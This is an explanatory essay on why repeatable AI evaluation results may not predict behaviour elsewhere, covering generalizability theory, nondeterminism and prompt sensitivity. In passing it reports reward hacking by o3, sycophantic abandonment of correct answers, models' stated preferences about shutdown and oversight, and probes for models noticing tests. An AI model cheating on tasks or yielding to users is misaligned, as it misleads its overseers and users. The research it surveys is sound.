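# Predictive validity and local consistency in AI evaluations: why a repeated result may not hold in other contexts

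## What repeating a result shows and what predicting one requires

An evaluation of a language model tests what the model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it solves a class of coding problems or gives way when a user disputes a correct answer. Developers and regulators usually want to know how the model will act in situations the test did not cover. For that, a result has to come out the same when somebody repeats the test, and it has to predict something beyond the test. These two properties are easy to confuse, but a result can be perfectly repeatable without predicting anything beyond the test.

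Suppose someone asks a model a thousand times when it puts questions to the user, and every time it picks "both before and after giving a first answer". Someone then asks it to plan a trip on a tight budget, and it writes the whole plan without asking anything. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this on a smaller scale. It gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about their typical behaviour, ten times each with the options shuffled, and compared the answers with what the same models did on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user. On the question about timing, 91.4% of the answers were "both before and after", but the models did that in 15.9% of the task runs. Across all 23 behaviours, a model's most frequent answer matched its most frequent behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random picking.

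The first ten answers predicted the eleventh well, but they were a poor guide to what the model would do with the next trip, and more repetition would not have helped.

### The vocabulary

*Context* means everything about a test other than the model itself: the wording, answer format, task, any earlier conversation, tools, surrounding software and user. *Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated under stated conditions. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal to apply the discipline of psychological testing to AI, counts agreement across repeated runs, paraphrases, random seeds, tool configurations and time as reliability. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another, so the conditions need to be stated. If all the repeats come from one context, or from a few nearly identical ones, *local consistency* is the more exact term.

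A *criterion* is the outcome that a test should predict, measured separately from the test. In the example above, the questionnaire is the test, and the criterion is how often the model asks questions while doing a task. *Predictive validity* is how well a test result forecasts a criterion observed later or in another context. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes this as whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment. *Transfer* means that a measured pattern holds in contexts other than those used to measure it. Transfer and predictive validity usually occur together, but a test can predict a criterion even when the pattern does not transfer. For example, if models that scored high on a sexism questionnaire reliably wrote the least sexist letters, the pattern would not transfer, but the questionnaire would still predict how sexist the letters were.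 The *construct* is the general property that a test should measure, such as honesty or commonsense reasoning. *Machine Psychometrics* gives the example of a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which should not merely measure politeness.

Most of this vocabulary comes from psychological testing, where psychologists still dispute how far traits, rather than situations, explain what people do. A university admission test, for example, is reliable if applicants who sat it again would score about the same, and it has predictive validity if the scores line up with grades a year later. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that psychologists commonly treat high reliability as necessary but not sufficient for high validity. It is necessary because a score that is mostly chance cannot track anything. It is not sufficient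 because a score can be consistently wrong, like a thermometer that reads three degrees too high every morning.

Methods borrowed from psychology do not fit language models exactly. Psychologists usually estimate reliability over a sample of people. Jung and colleagues left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis, two standard tools for validating human tests, because it is unclear what a proper sample of language models would be. They treated each model as one individual, which is also how most people read a model's test result.

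### From resampling to real use

A "repeat" can be very similar to the original test or very different from it. The table lists types of repeat in order of how much they differ from the original.

| Step | What changes | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, sampled again | Only chance in generating the text | The answer to this prompt is stable in this set-up |
| Paraphrase | The wording, with the meaning held fixed | The answer does not hang on one phrasing |
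| New items, same format | The particular questions | A claim about the family of questions that the items represent |
| New format | The way of answering, for example free text in place of listed options | A claim about the model's response to the topic, apart from its handling of one answer format |
| New task | The model has to act on the issue, where before it only answered a question about it | A claim about behaviour in tasks of that sort |
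| Real use | Users, tools, stakes and length of conversation, often all together | A forecast for that kind of use, while users and software stay similar |

Even repeating a test on the same model can be difficult, because commercial models change and a name may not identify a specific version. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), which adapts survey methods from economics to language models, notes that two of its newest models were available only under undated names, so a later run might reach a different model. Someone who repeats a test under such a name and gets a different result cannot tell whether the test is unreliable or the model was replaced.

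The same paper shows that agreement on new items in an old format can mean little. It has a model vote on proposals at different prices and tests whether the votes are consistent with one another. A model that had learned a formula, such as a set percentage of household income that falls with distance, would also pass, and the tests could not distinguish it from a model that weighed each scenario. Passing shows that the answers are coherent but doesn't show that they are right. The model also never pays, so only tests in which it acts could show whether its conduct would match its votes.

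Jung and colleagues took several of these steps in one study. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Answers were acceptably consistent when the researchers rephrased the items, but markedly less so when they reversed the order of the answer options. The researchers then had the models write reference letters for male and female candidates, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. Despite the consistency under rephrasing, questionnaire scores did not match behaviour on these tasks for any of the three constructs, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative.

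Some patterns do hold across tasks. Song and colleagues also built a profile of each model from its behavior on a random tenth of their tasks, then looked for the nearest match among profiles built from the remaining tasks. The match was the same model 80% of the time and a model from the same family 99% of the time. With half the tasks in each set, the figures rose to 90% and 100%. Observing the models therefore revealed something stable in how they work across tasks, although asking them did not. However, all the tasks used the same tools, system prompt and simulated user design, so the result is good evidence that the patterns hold on new tasks but does not show whether they hold with real users.

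These results also show that each step in the table needs its own check, because passing one does not guarantee passing those below it. In *AgentHabit*, the observed profiles carried over from one task to another, but the questionnaire answers did not carry over to the tasks.

### Why the same answer comes back

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate token, and a sampler picks one. The *temperature* setting controls how freely the sampler departs from the most probable token. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49 on a yes-or-no question. If the sampler follows those probabilities, a thousand runs will split almost evenly. At temperature zero, the answer will be "yes" every time. The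 model's probabilities are nearly tied in both cases, so even though the unanimous "yes" looks like a firm disposition, a small change in the question's wording could change it to "no".

In practice, even temperature zero does not guarantee identical text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 completions matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes many users' requests together, and the number it handles at once varies with the load. The number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of figures, and a different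 order gives slightly different rounding. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the rounding determines which one is chosen. Once the engineers used routines that keep the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 completions were identical.

The differences there were trivial, but that is not always the case. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces variation to batch size and the number and type of processors, and finds it most pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering. A rounding difference in an early token can change the steps that follow and, in turn, the model's accuracy.

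Removing this noise helps evaluators reproduce a score exactly, but it adds no information about other prompts. A thousand identical completions amount to one observation of how the model handles one input. An evaluator who can do a thousand runs and wants to know about a general tendency learns more from a thousand different prompts, as the variance formulas show. The spread between repeats therefore can't be used to estimate the spread between contexts, which can be large even when every repeat is identical.

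### Three targets of prediction

The faulty thermometer can't show whether the pond will freeze, but it can still show which of two mornings was colder. The usefulness of a model's test results likewise depends on what someone wants to predict. A buyer choosing between models needs their *ranking*. A developer deciding where to put safeguards needs to know how *one model's behaviour changes between conditions*, for example whether it gives way to users more often on law than on physics. Anyone estimating the harm from a million conversations needs the *absolute rate* of a behaviour in one model.

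Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Suppose three models misbehave in 1%, 2% and 4% of test runs, and in 10%, 30% and 35% of conversations with real users. The test ranks the models correctly, but a forecast based on its rates would be too low by a factor of about ten.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, scored two of the targets separately. They measured how often models showed a behaviour under many different conditions, across nine evaluations, and asked each model to predict its own rates. One score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, which is higher when a model correctly predicts where it does worse. Separate scores recorded the size and direction of the errors in the predicted rates. Predictions from a bare description of the situation were reliable, in that one half of the elicited answers agreed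 with the other half. But their average correlation with behaviour was only +0.04, and they were on average 19 percentage points below the measured rates.

The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer under pushback in different academic subjects, and it predicted 0% for each. These predictions were perfectly consistent, but because they never varied, they could not rank the subjects, and their correlation with the measured rates is undefined. The average measured rate of the other models, which can be calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated at +0.37 with Llama's actual rates across subjects. On a capability test, the same kind of average reached +0.83 across the models studied, because models tend to do badly in the same subjects. A forecaster could therefore predict fairly well which subjects a model will do badly in without knowing whether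 it is better than other models.

The absolute rate of a behavior may be the hardest result to predict, since almost any change of context can alter it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in every run of one task but in 0.7% of runs across another suite, so neither figure can be treated as o3's general rate of cheating.

### A formal account of a model's traits

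*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses only observable behaviour to define traits such as truthfulness and harmlessness, which people often treat as features a model carries from one setting to another. An input *c* is drawn from a distribution of inputs *d*, and the model produces a response *r* with probability *p*(*r* | *c*). (The paper calls *c* the context, in a narrower sense than the one above.) A record of behaviour is a list of such pairs, ⟨(*c*₀, *r*₀), …, (*c*ₙ, *r*ₙ)⟩. A *character trait measure* is any function *m* that turns a record into a score *s*, such as the percentage of questions answered truthfully, and the trait is that score. A *character* is a collection of traits.

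Inputs and responses both vary, so fresh records give a distribution of scores. A model *consistently* exhibits trait *s* to the extent that the average of (*s*ᵢ − *s*)² over the records is small. This is the mathematical definition of local consistency. Every term in it depends on *d*, and it does not specify what happens under another distribution. Ward and colleagues accept this and warn that the consistency they observed may not generalise to other contexts or methods of evaluation.

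Their sampling method further limits what the reported consistency means. For the experiments on beliefs and intentions, they set the temperature to zero, assumed one fixed response per question, and repeatedly drew sets of questions. The spread they report therefore reflects which questions were in each set. With pass-or-fail scoring, the average score also determines that spread for a given set size. In sets of 100 questions, a model that passes 98% of the time has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 5 for a model that passes half the time. Models with very high or very low scores will look consistent for that reason alone, as the paper's appendix acknowledges.

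The more useful part of the framework concerns conversations, where each input includes everything that came before. Ward and colleagues divide an interaction into periods and score each one. A trait is *stationary* if the distribution of scores stays the same from one period to the next. It is *reflective* if the expected score in a new period equals the score in the earlier one. For example, if truthfulness is reflective, a model that gave three true answers out of its previous ten would then answer truthfully about 30% of the time. Evaluators cannot distinguish stationary traits from reflective ones if every test starts a new conversation.

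Ward and colleagues filled the start of a conversation with answers of their own choosing and then let the model continue. GPT-4's harmfulness was approximately stationary, meaning that its later scores had much the same distribution whatever mixture of harmful and harmless replies came first. The older davinci model mirrored the replies it was given. The results for truthfulness were more mixed. After ten exchanges with many false answers, GPT-4's average score barely moved, but its scores varied far more, which the mean alone would not have shown. With longer runs of false answers, GPT-4 began to mirror them, while the weaker models did not. The researchers suspect that only GPT-4 was capable enough to pick up the pattern.

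## How the statistics separate chance from context

Ward and colleagues' measure of consistency shows how much a trait score changes on fresh inputs from the same distribution. A forecast also has to account for how much the score changes when the context does. Researchers can estimate the two separately with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 for educational and psychological tests, where a pupil's mark depends on the pupil, the questions and the marker. Researchers use it to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each source, and then to project how stable the marks would be with more questions, markers or repeats.

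### The parts of a score

For language models, the simplest version treats the score of one response as a sum:

score = overall mean + model + context + model-by-context interaction + chance

Suppose evaluators score how well models stand by correct answers when users dispute them, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the overall mean is 70. One model averages 75, so its model term is +5. Across all models, scores on law questions average 10 points below the overall mean, so the context term for law is −10. Adding both terms to the overall mean gives the model an expected score of 65 on law. It averages 57, so the interaction term is −8, which reflects a weakness on law specific to this model. If one of its responses on law scores 69, the chance term for that response is +12.

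The *variance components* measure how much each term varies. Model variance is large when some models do better than others in nearly every context. Context variance is large when some contexts are harder for every model. Interaction variance is large when the models' ranking changes from one context to the next. Chance variance is large when the same model responds differently to the same input.

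Only the chance term varies when a test is repeated in one context. Averaging 100 responses cuts the chance variance to a hundredth, but it doesn't reduce the model, context and interaction terms, because they are the same in all 100 responses.

An evaluator needs at least two responses from each model in each context to tell interaction from chance. With only one, a surprisingly low score could reflect either the model's weakness in that context or chance. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits variance into item difficulty, prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variation, but its main analysis uses only two components, so it treats its figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. Each repeat must also be newly generated. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied benchmarks in which one language model judges the answers of others. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were exact copies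 that the connecting service had stored from an earlier call. Treating these copies as new judgments would have put the chance variance at zero.

### Four hundred responses in one context or in many

An invented example shows how much the allocation of runs matters. Every model faces the same contexts. The model variance is 25 squared percentage points, the interaction variance is 100, and the chance variance is 400 per response, so the standard deviations are 5, 10 and 20 percentage points.

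An evaluator collects 400 responses from each model in one context. The chance variance of a model's average is 400/400 = 1, so the variance of the averages across models is 25 (model) + 100 (interaction) + 1 (chance) = 126. If the evaluator repeats the test in the same context, only the chance term changes, and the two sets of scores correlate at 125/126 = 0.99. In a new context, the interaction term changes too, and the correlation falls to 25/126 = 0.20.

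Now the evaluator spreads the same 400 responses over ten contexts, with 40 in each. The interaction variance falls to 100/10 = 10, the chance variance is still 1, and the total is 36. The model's share of that total is 25/36 = 0.69. This share is the *generalizability coefficient*: the expected proportion of the variation in scores that reflects stable differences between models across the contexts one wants to speak about. It is also the correlation to expect with an average over ten fresh contexts. With *J* contexts and *R* responses in each, the formula is

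coefficient = *V*(model) / [*V*(model) + *V*(interaction)/*J* + *V*(chance)/(*J* × *R*)]

| Contexts | Responses in each | Interaction variance left | Chance variance left | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.95 |

Collecting ten times as many responses in one context doesn't visibly change the coefficient, but spreading the original 400 responses across 400 contexts, with one response in each, brings it to 0.95. New contexts usually take more work than reruns because somebody has to write them.

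The same components determine how large a gap between two models must be to distinguish it from error. Anand gives the smallest detectable difference, at 95% confidence, as about 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), where the error variance includes every component except the model term. In the example, that is 28 points for one context and 9 for ten. An evaluator who counted only chance would calculate 2.8 points and treat a 5-point lead in one context as decisive, even though a change of context could easily reverse it.

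In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) found a similar pattern in real data. The study asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing memory between conversations, using five question formats and five repeats of each. The coefficient for a model's ordering of the outcomes was 0.348. Hung projected that doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common threshold for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

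That average combines outcomes with very different coefficients. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the coefficient for human oversight was 0.894, so the models' relative willingness to accept oversight was largely consistent across formats. For four outcomes, including deletion of a model's weights (the numbers that define it), Hung found no stable difference between models. These figures come from only five models, because the other three gave too many answers that could not be scored.

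### Rankings and absolute rates

The worked example left out the context term, which is legitimate for rankings. If two models take the same test, a hard context lowers both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change the difference between them. Only the interactions and chance can distort that difference. This holds only if both models are tested in the same contexts. If two developers publish scores from different tests, the difference between the scores also includes the difference between the tests.

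An absolute rate has no second score to subtract, so the context term counts as error. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports one coefficient for relative comparisons and another for absolute scores. In that study language models rate patients, so the patient corresponds to the model being evaluated here. The relative coefficient, *Eρ*², counts only interactions that involve the patient as error. The absolute coefficient, Φ, also counts effects that don't involve the patient, such as a rater scoring everybody too high.

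If the context variance in the invented example is 225 (a standard deviation of 15 points), it adds 22.5 to the error over ten contexts. The absolute coefficient is then 25/58.5 = 0.43, compared with 0.69 for rankings. For a single model, the standard error is easier to interpret than the coefficient. With one context, the measured score typically differs from the model's overall average by √(225 + 100 + 1), or about 18 points. A standard error calculated only from the scatter of the 400 responses would be 1 point.

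This error is especially serious when failures are rare. Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent runs in one context without a failure. If its true failure rate in that context were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1%, but only for that context. If 10% of real use takes place in another context, where the model fails 60% of the time, the overall failure rate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%, or sixty times the bound, even if the model never fails anywhere else.

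The evaluator's arithmetic is correct, but the 3,000 runs provide no information about the other context. On their own, they can rule out only an overall failure rate above roughly 10%, because every interaction in the untested tenth might fail. A random sample of just fifty interactions from real use would include at least one failure with a probability of 1 − 0.94⁵⁰, or about 95%. But a sample that small would almost certainly miss the dangerous context if it made up only a ten-thousandth of real use.

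### The ceiling on correlations

Researchers who check predictive validity often correlate test scores with a criterion. Chance and context add variation to both measures without making them vary together, so they pull the correlation towards zero. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the correlation one can expect to observe has a ceiling:

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

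If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9 and the measured behaviour has a reliability of 0.4, the highest correlation we can expect to observe between them is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60. An observed correlation of 0.45 would then correspond to 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 between error-free scores. The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of both reliability estimates.

Reliability from repeats in one context is the wrong figure to use when the test and the criterion come from different contexts. Suppose two traits have the variances of the worked example, and models' general levels of the two traits are perfectly correlated. A researcher measures each trait in one context, using a different context for each. Repeats give each measure a reliability of 0.99, which suggests a ceiling of 0.99 on the correlation between them. But across contexts each measure's reliability is 0.20, so the ceiling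 is also 0.20. The researcher will probably find a correlation near 0.20 and conclude that the traits are only weakly related. If both measures instead come from the same context, its peculiarities may affect both, and the correlation can be higher than it would be elsewhere.

### Perfect agreement without a reliability coefficient

A low or undefined coefficient does not always mean that a behaviour is unstable. Suppose every model refuses a certain request in every run and every context tested. Any two runs agree, and refusal is a good forecast for contexts of that kind. But because nothing varies, either between models or within them, the generalizability coefficient is 0/0. Llama's constant prediction of 0% in the study by Blandfort and Pawar had an undefined correlation for the same reason. If one model complies once, the coefficient will be close to zero, although agreement is still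 nearly perfect. This happens because these coefficients measure reliability as how well results tell models apart, whereas agreement is how often results match, even when all models behave the same way.

The same thing happens with Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two people or programs that sort items into categories. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement to expect from chance, and divides by the most that chance leaves room for. Anand had a model and a person check whether each of 30 papers stated how many test items it used. They agreed on 86.7% of the papers. But the person answered yes for all 30, which makes the expected agreement 86.7% as well, so kappa is zero. (The paper calls it undefined, which would be correct only if both had answered yes every time.)

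Coefficients also depend on which models are in the study. Anand scored 42 systems, each a model with a particular prompt set-up, using models from 2024 through the 2026 frontier. On questions the study had selected to tell systems apart, differences between systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance in scores across the full range, but 1.9% among ten current frontier models. On Arena-Hard, a public set of difficult prompts, the share fell much less, from 19.2% to 15.7%. A test can therefore reliably separate old models from new ones and still be of little use to a buyer choosing between current frontier models.

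### What researchers found when they measured the components

Several studies have measured where the variation in benchmark scores comes from, and the largest source differs from one benchmark to another. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, took the simplest case, one model on a benchmark with right and wrong answers. The model has some probability of answering each prompt correctly. Let μ be the average of these probabilities, σ² their variance between prompts, *n* the number of prompts and *k* the number of responses to each. The variance of the benchmark score is

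(μ − μ² − σ²)/(*nk*) + σ²/*n*

The term on the left is the within-prompt variance, which extra responses can reduce toward zero. The term on the right comes from differences between prompts and does not contain *k*. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 responses per prompt from four open models on four benchmarks. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with 756 prompts, the smaller Llama model scored 29.0%. By the formula, the standard error would be about 1.65 percentage points with one response per prompt. It was 1.00 with 50 responses, and would still be about 0.98 with an unlimited number.

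Not all of Zhang and colleagues' results fit the formula. Independent sampling should produce a gap of about 3 points between the best and worst of 50 runs, but the same model's best and worst runs on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 mathematics problems, were 18.6 points apart. Something else probably changed between runs. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the formula treats prompts as independent, although prompts on the same subject or from the same source tend to be alike. When they are, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

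Whether the between-prompt term counts as error depends on what is being estimated. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The choice of questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy, so its intervals are wider, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about the validity of logical statements, more of the variation came from repeated answers to the same question.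 This difference can't be seen from the averages alone, but it means that extra responses per question would help more on the logic task and extra questions more on the table task.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) applied the decomposition to whole testing procedures, including the judges and the wording of their instructions. One data set contained 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models decided whether each answer was safe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall safety score, and judges' disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions by itself contributed less than 0.5%. Repeated runs also contributed less than 0.5%, partly because the design already averaged over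 several runs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded Messing's work.

More data can make a confidence interval less reliable when all the data come from one set-up. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Messing calculated intervals for comparisons between pairs of answers, using one judge with one wording, and took the average over all three judges and five wordings as the true value. The intervals performed reasonably at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 only 78% contained the true value, because they had narrowed around the result for that judge and that wording. The test shows how badly one set-up represents the whole panel, but not whether the panel was right.

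Anand worked out the consequence for benchmarks with a single judge. If judges differ over which systems are better, the coefficient cannot rise above

*V*(system) / [*V*(system) + *V*(system-by-judge interaction)]

however many questions the benchmark contains, because each new question goes to the same judge. In effect the judge is one context. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.600 across nine judges, which included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. Across the six current models it was 0.798, still just short of 0.80. With 30 questions, reaching 0.80 would take 25 judges drawn from the wider group or five from the current one.

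Better scoring instructions helped more than adding judges. The figures above come from a general 0–5 scale. When Anand switched to MT-Bench's own instructions, with a 1–10 scale and reference answers for some subjects, the number of judges needed on matched material fell from 18 to 3. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring them, they hardly disagreed about systems, and the ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986. That comparison had only 11 systems, and it introduced a new bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can cancel much of this bias by showing every pair in both orders.

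The result also depends on what counts as a model. More than half of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from different prompt set-ups of the same model. When Anand measured underlying models rather than systems, the nine-judge ceiling dropped from 0.600 to 0.404.

The choice of model can affect a result more than the context does. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 100 responses from each of 12 models to each of 10 creativity prompts. The choice of model explained 51% of the variance in the number of ideas per response, repeated sampling 34% and the prompt 4%. For originality, the model explained 41%, the prompt 36% and sampling 11%. Models that produced many ideas for one prompt therefore tended to do so for the others, though ten creativity prompts are a narrow range of contexts.

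These estimates all need many models, because the model variance is the numerator of every coefficient. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reported an *Eρ*² of 0.251 for safety scores, but with only five models, the 95% interval ran from 0.000 to 0.879.

### When the contexts are not a sample

All these projections assume that the tested contexts are independent draws from a defined population and that the forecast is about that same population. If so, averaging over ten contexts cuts the interaction variance to a tenth. But evaluators usually choose contexts because they are convenient or interesting, so the coefficient may describe a population of no practical interest.

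The share of variance attributed to wording can depend heavily on which wordings are included in the population. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, four wordings of the instructions together explained 2.7% of the variance. A fifth left out the request to answer with a letter, and many responses ran on until the system cut them off. Messing excluded it because all wordings should ask for the same kind of answer. If the analysis had kept it and marked the unfinished responses wrong, wording would have explained 70%. The 2.7% figure is relevant to someone whose users always see well-formed instructions, but it is too low for someone whose users write their own.

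Contexts can also be less independent than they look. One of Hung's five formats asked a model to choose between outcomes, and another asked it to predict its own choice. Their average results correlated at 0.99, so the two formats are close to a single context. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect whether it registers that it is being tested. The method compares activity under prompts that announce a test with activity under prompts that look like normal use. Noël wrote six prompts of each type and combined them into 36 pairs. Across four models, unlimited test items would have raised the coefficient for a single pair from 0.018 to only 0.021, while averaging over unlimited pairs would have raised it to 0.541. But the 36 pairs reuse the same twelve prompts. The full design's coefficient was 0.629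 when the analysis treated the pairs as independent draws, and 0.257 when it accounted for this reuse. Noël adds that the size of the wording effect depends partly on the design, because a designed set of prompts is not a sample of what researchers write.

An evaluator who cares about only a few known contexts and can test them all does not need to sample contexts. The evaluator can then treat the interaction as part of the result instead of as error, either by reporting each context separately or by weighting the results by how often each context occurs in use. Messing treats judge models as fixed in this way, because people normally choose a judge on purpose and do not want to generalise to all possible judges. Results obtained this way do not support claims about contexts that were not tested.

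Even a high coefficient does not help predict results for a different population. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* describes an imagined coding benchmark whose rankings barely change when someone runs it twice. Its questions come from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are those that had the site in their training data. Adding more questions from the site would make the ranking more precise, but no better at predicting how well the models program elsewhere.

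Variance components also do not detect an error that every model or judge shares, because it produces no disagreement. Anand compared judge models with experts on a summarisation data set. Going from 10 questions and one judge to 50 questions and nine judges raised the coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and stopped improving well before the largest combination. Hardy and Kim (2026) found a more serious case in *Knowledge without Wisdom*. They had 16 language models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons, and compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with estimates of how much each teacher's pupils learned. The models agreed with one another more than with the observers, and their ratings often went in the opposite direction to the learning estimates. The choice of model and prompt reliably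 explained only 15% of the error relative to those estimates. Combining the models made the match with learning worse, even when Hardy and Kim counted only unanimous verdicts.

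## How wording, answer format and surrounding software change a result

Variance components measure how much a score depends on context, but they do not identify the cause, which is often how the evaluator presents the question. A model receives a question together with an instruction, sometimes a list of answers, and sometimes text from other software. Any of these can change the model's answer, and some can change the mark without changing the answer.

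### Cues, order and readings of the task

Multiple-choice options can raise a model's score on questions it could not answer without them. Suppose a model can answer 60% of a set of questions without seeing any options. It scores 60% when it has to write its answers. If each question has four options, it can guess on the rest and score 60 + 40/4 = 70% on average. If it can also rule out two wrong options each time, its average score rises to 80%. *Safety Under Scaffolding* cites earlier evidence that language models benefit in this way. Wang and colleagues found that models often pick the option that seems least wrong, and Chandak and colleagues found that the options in many well-known benchmarks give away information about the answer.

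Multiple-choice options can also lower a model's score on a safety test. A sycophancy question might introduce a user with strong political views, ask for an opinion, and list the answer the user would like to hear as one of the options. A model that would have written a balanced reply may pick that answer.

Option order matters because models tend to favour certain positions. If a model picks the first option whenever it is unsure, it gives the same answer each time the options appear in the same order. This looks like a firm preference for that answer until someone shuffles the options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, cited in the same review, changed accuracy by between 13% and 75% across several benchmarks just by reordering the options.

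Wording can also change how a model interprets the task. *Safety Under Scaffolding* tested this on BBQ, a bias benchmark that asks questions about people in a short passage. Some passages contain the answer, and for the others the correct response is that it cannot be determined. The study sent 300 questions through a chain of four model calls and varied only the instructions. With minimal instructions, every model's accuracy stayed within 4 points of its baseline. All six models lost between 2.3 and 22 points when the instructions pressed them to look for bias. When the passage did contain the answer, the share of "cannot be determined" responses rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The instructions may have made the models more alert to bias or may have set a stricter standard of proof, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

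A *scaffold* is software that runs around a model and splits tasks, adds instructions, calls tools or combines several model outputs. It can change the question the model receives. For example, if a scaffold divides a question into parts and sends each part to a separate model call, each call lacks any information left out of its part.

### Large swings and their explanation

*The ICL Consistency Test* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) documented large effects of presentation early on. The researchers gave eight Llama and Alpaca models the same 600 items in 96 set-ups, which differed in the instructions and in the solved examples that came before each item. The models had to judge how two sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The large models' scores ranged from below chance to 67%, depending on the set-up. The researchers also measured agreement between a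 model's answers with and without each feature of the set-up, and Cohen's kappa never exceeded 0.75. Models with extra training in following instructions were more consistent, and among those the larger ones did better.

Some of that inconsistency is a response to relevant details. Some set-ups used examples from a different task, or examples that all had the same label, which could reasonably mislead a model. It is more telling that two groups of instructions both gave high accuracy but led to very different answers, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

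*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews later work on the subject. Mizrahi and colleagues collected over 6.5 million evaluations from 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing a prompt changed the models' rankings as well as their scores. For one Llama 2 model, scores on the best and worst prompts differed by 45 points.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes many of these swings to scoring. A program that looks for the text "Answer: B" will mark "The second option is correct" as wrong, even if B is the second option. If one prompt template leads a model to answer with letters and another leads it to write sentences, its accuracy will appear to change even though only its phrasing has changed. Another common scoring method ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the listed options. Those probabilities can also shift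 with the template.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates, and compared older scoring methods with a judge model that was given the question, the correct answer and the response. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's score ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the older scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 under the judge. The average correlation between templates in how they ranked four open models rose from 0.30 under the older scoring to 0.92 under the judge. On MATH, where the scoring program already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, the correlation was about 0.96 with either method. Automated scoring therefore works well if it accepts every acceptable answer.

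The judge did not remove all the variation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the rankings of the four open models correlated at only 0.50 between templates. Human annotators also marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The other 27% had right answers in some templates and wrong answers in others, and on GPQA Diamond this share was 48%. Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence that templates have little effect, but a person who asks one of the other questions may get a wrong answer because of how they asked it.

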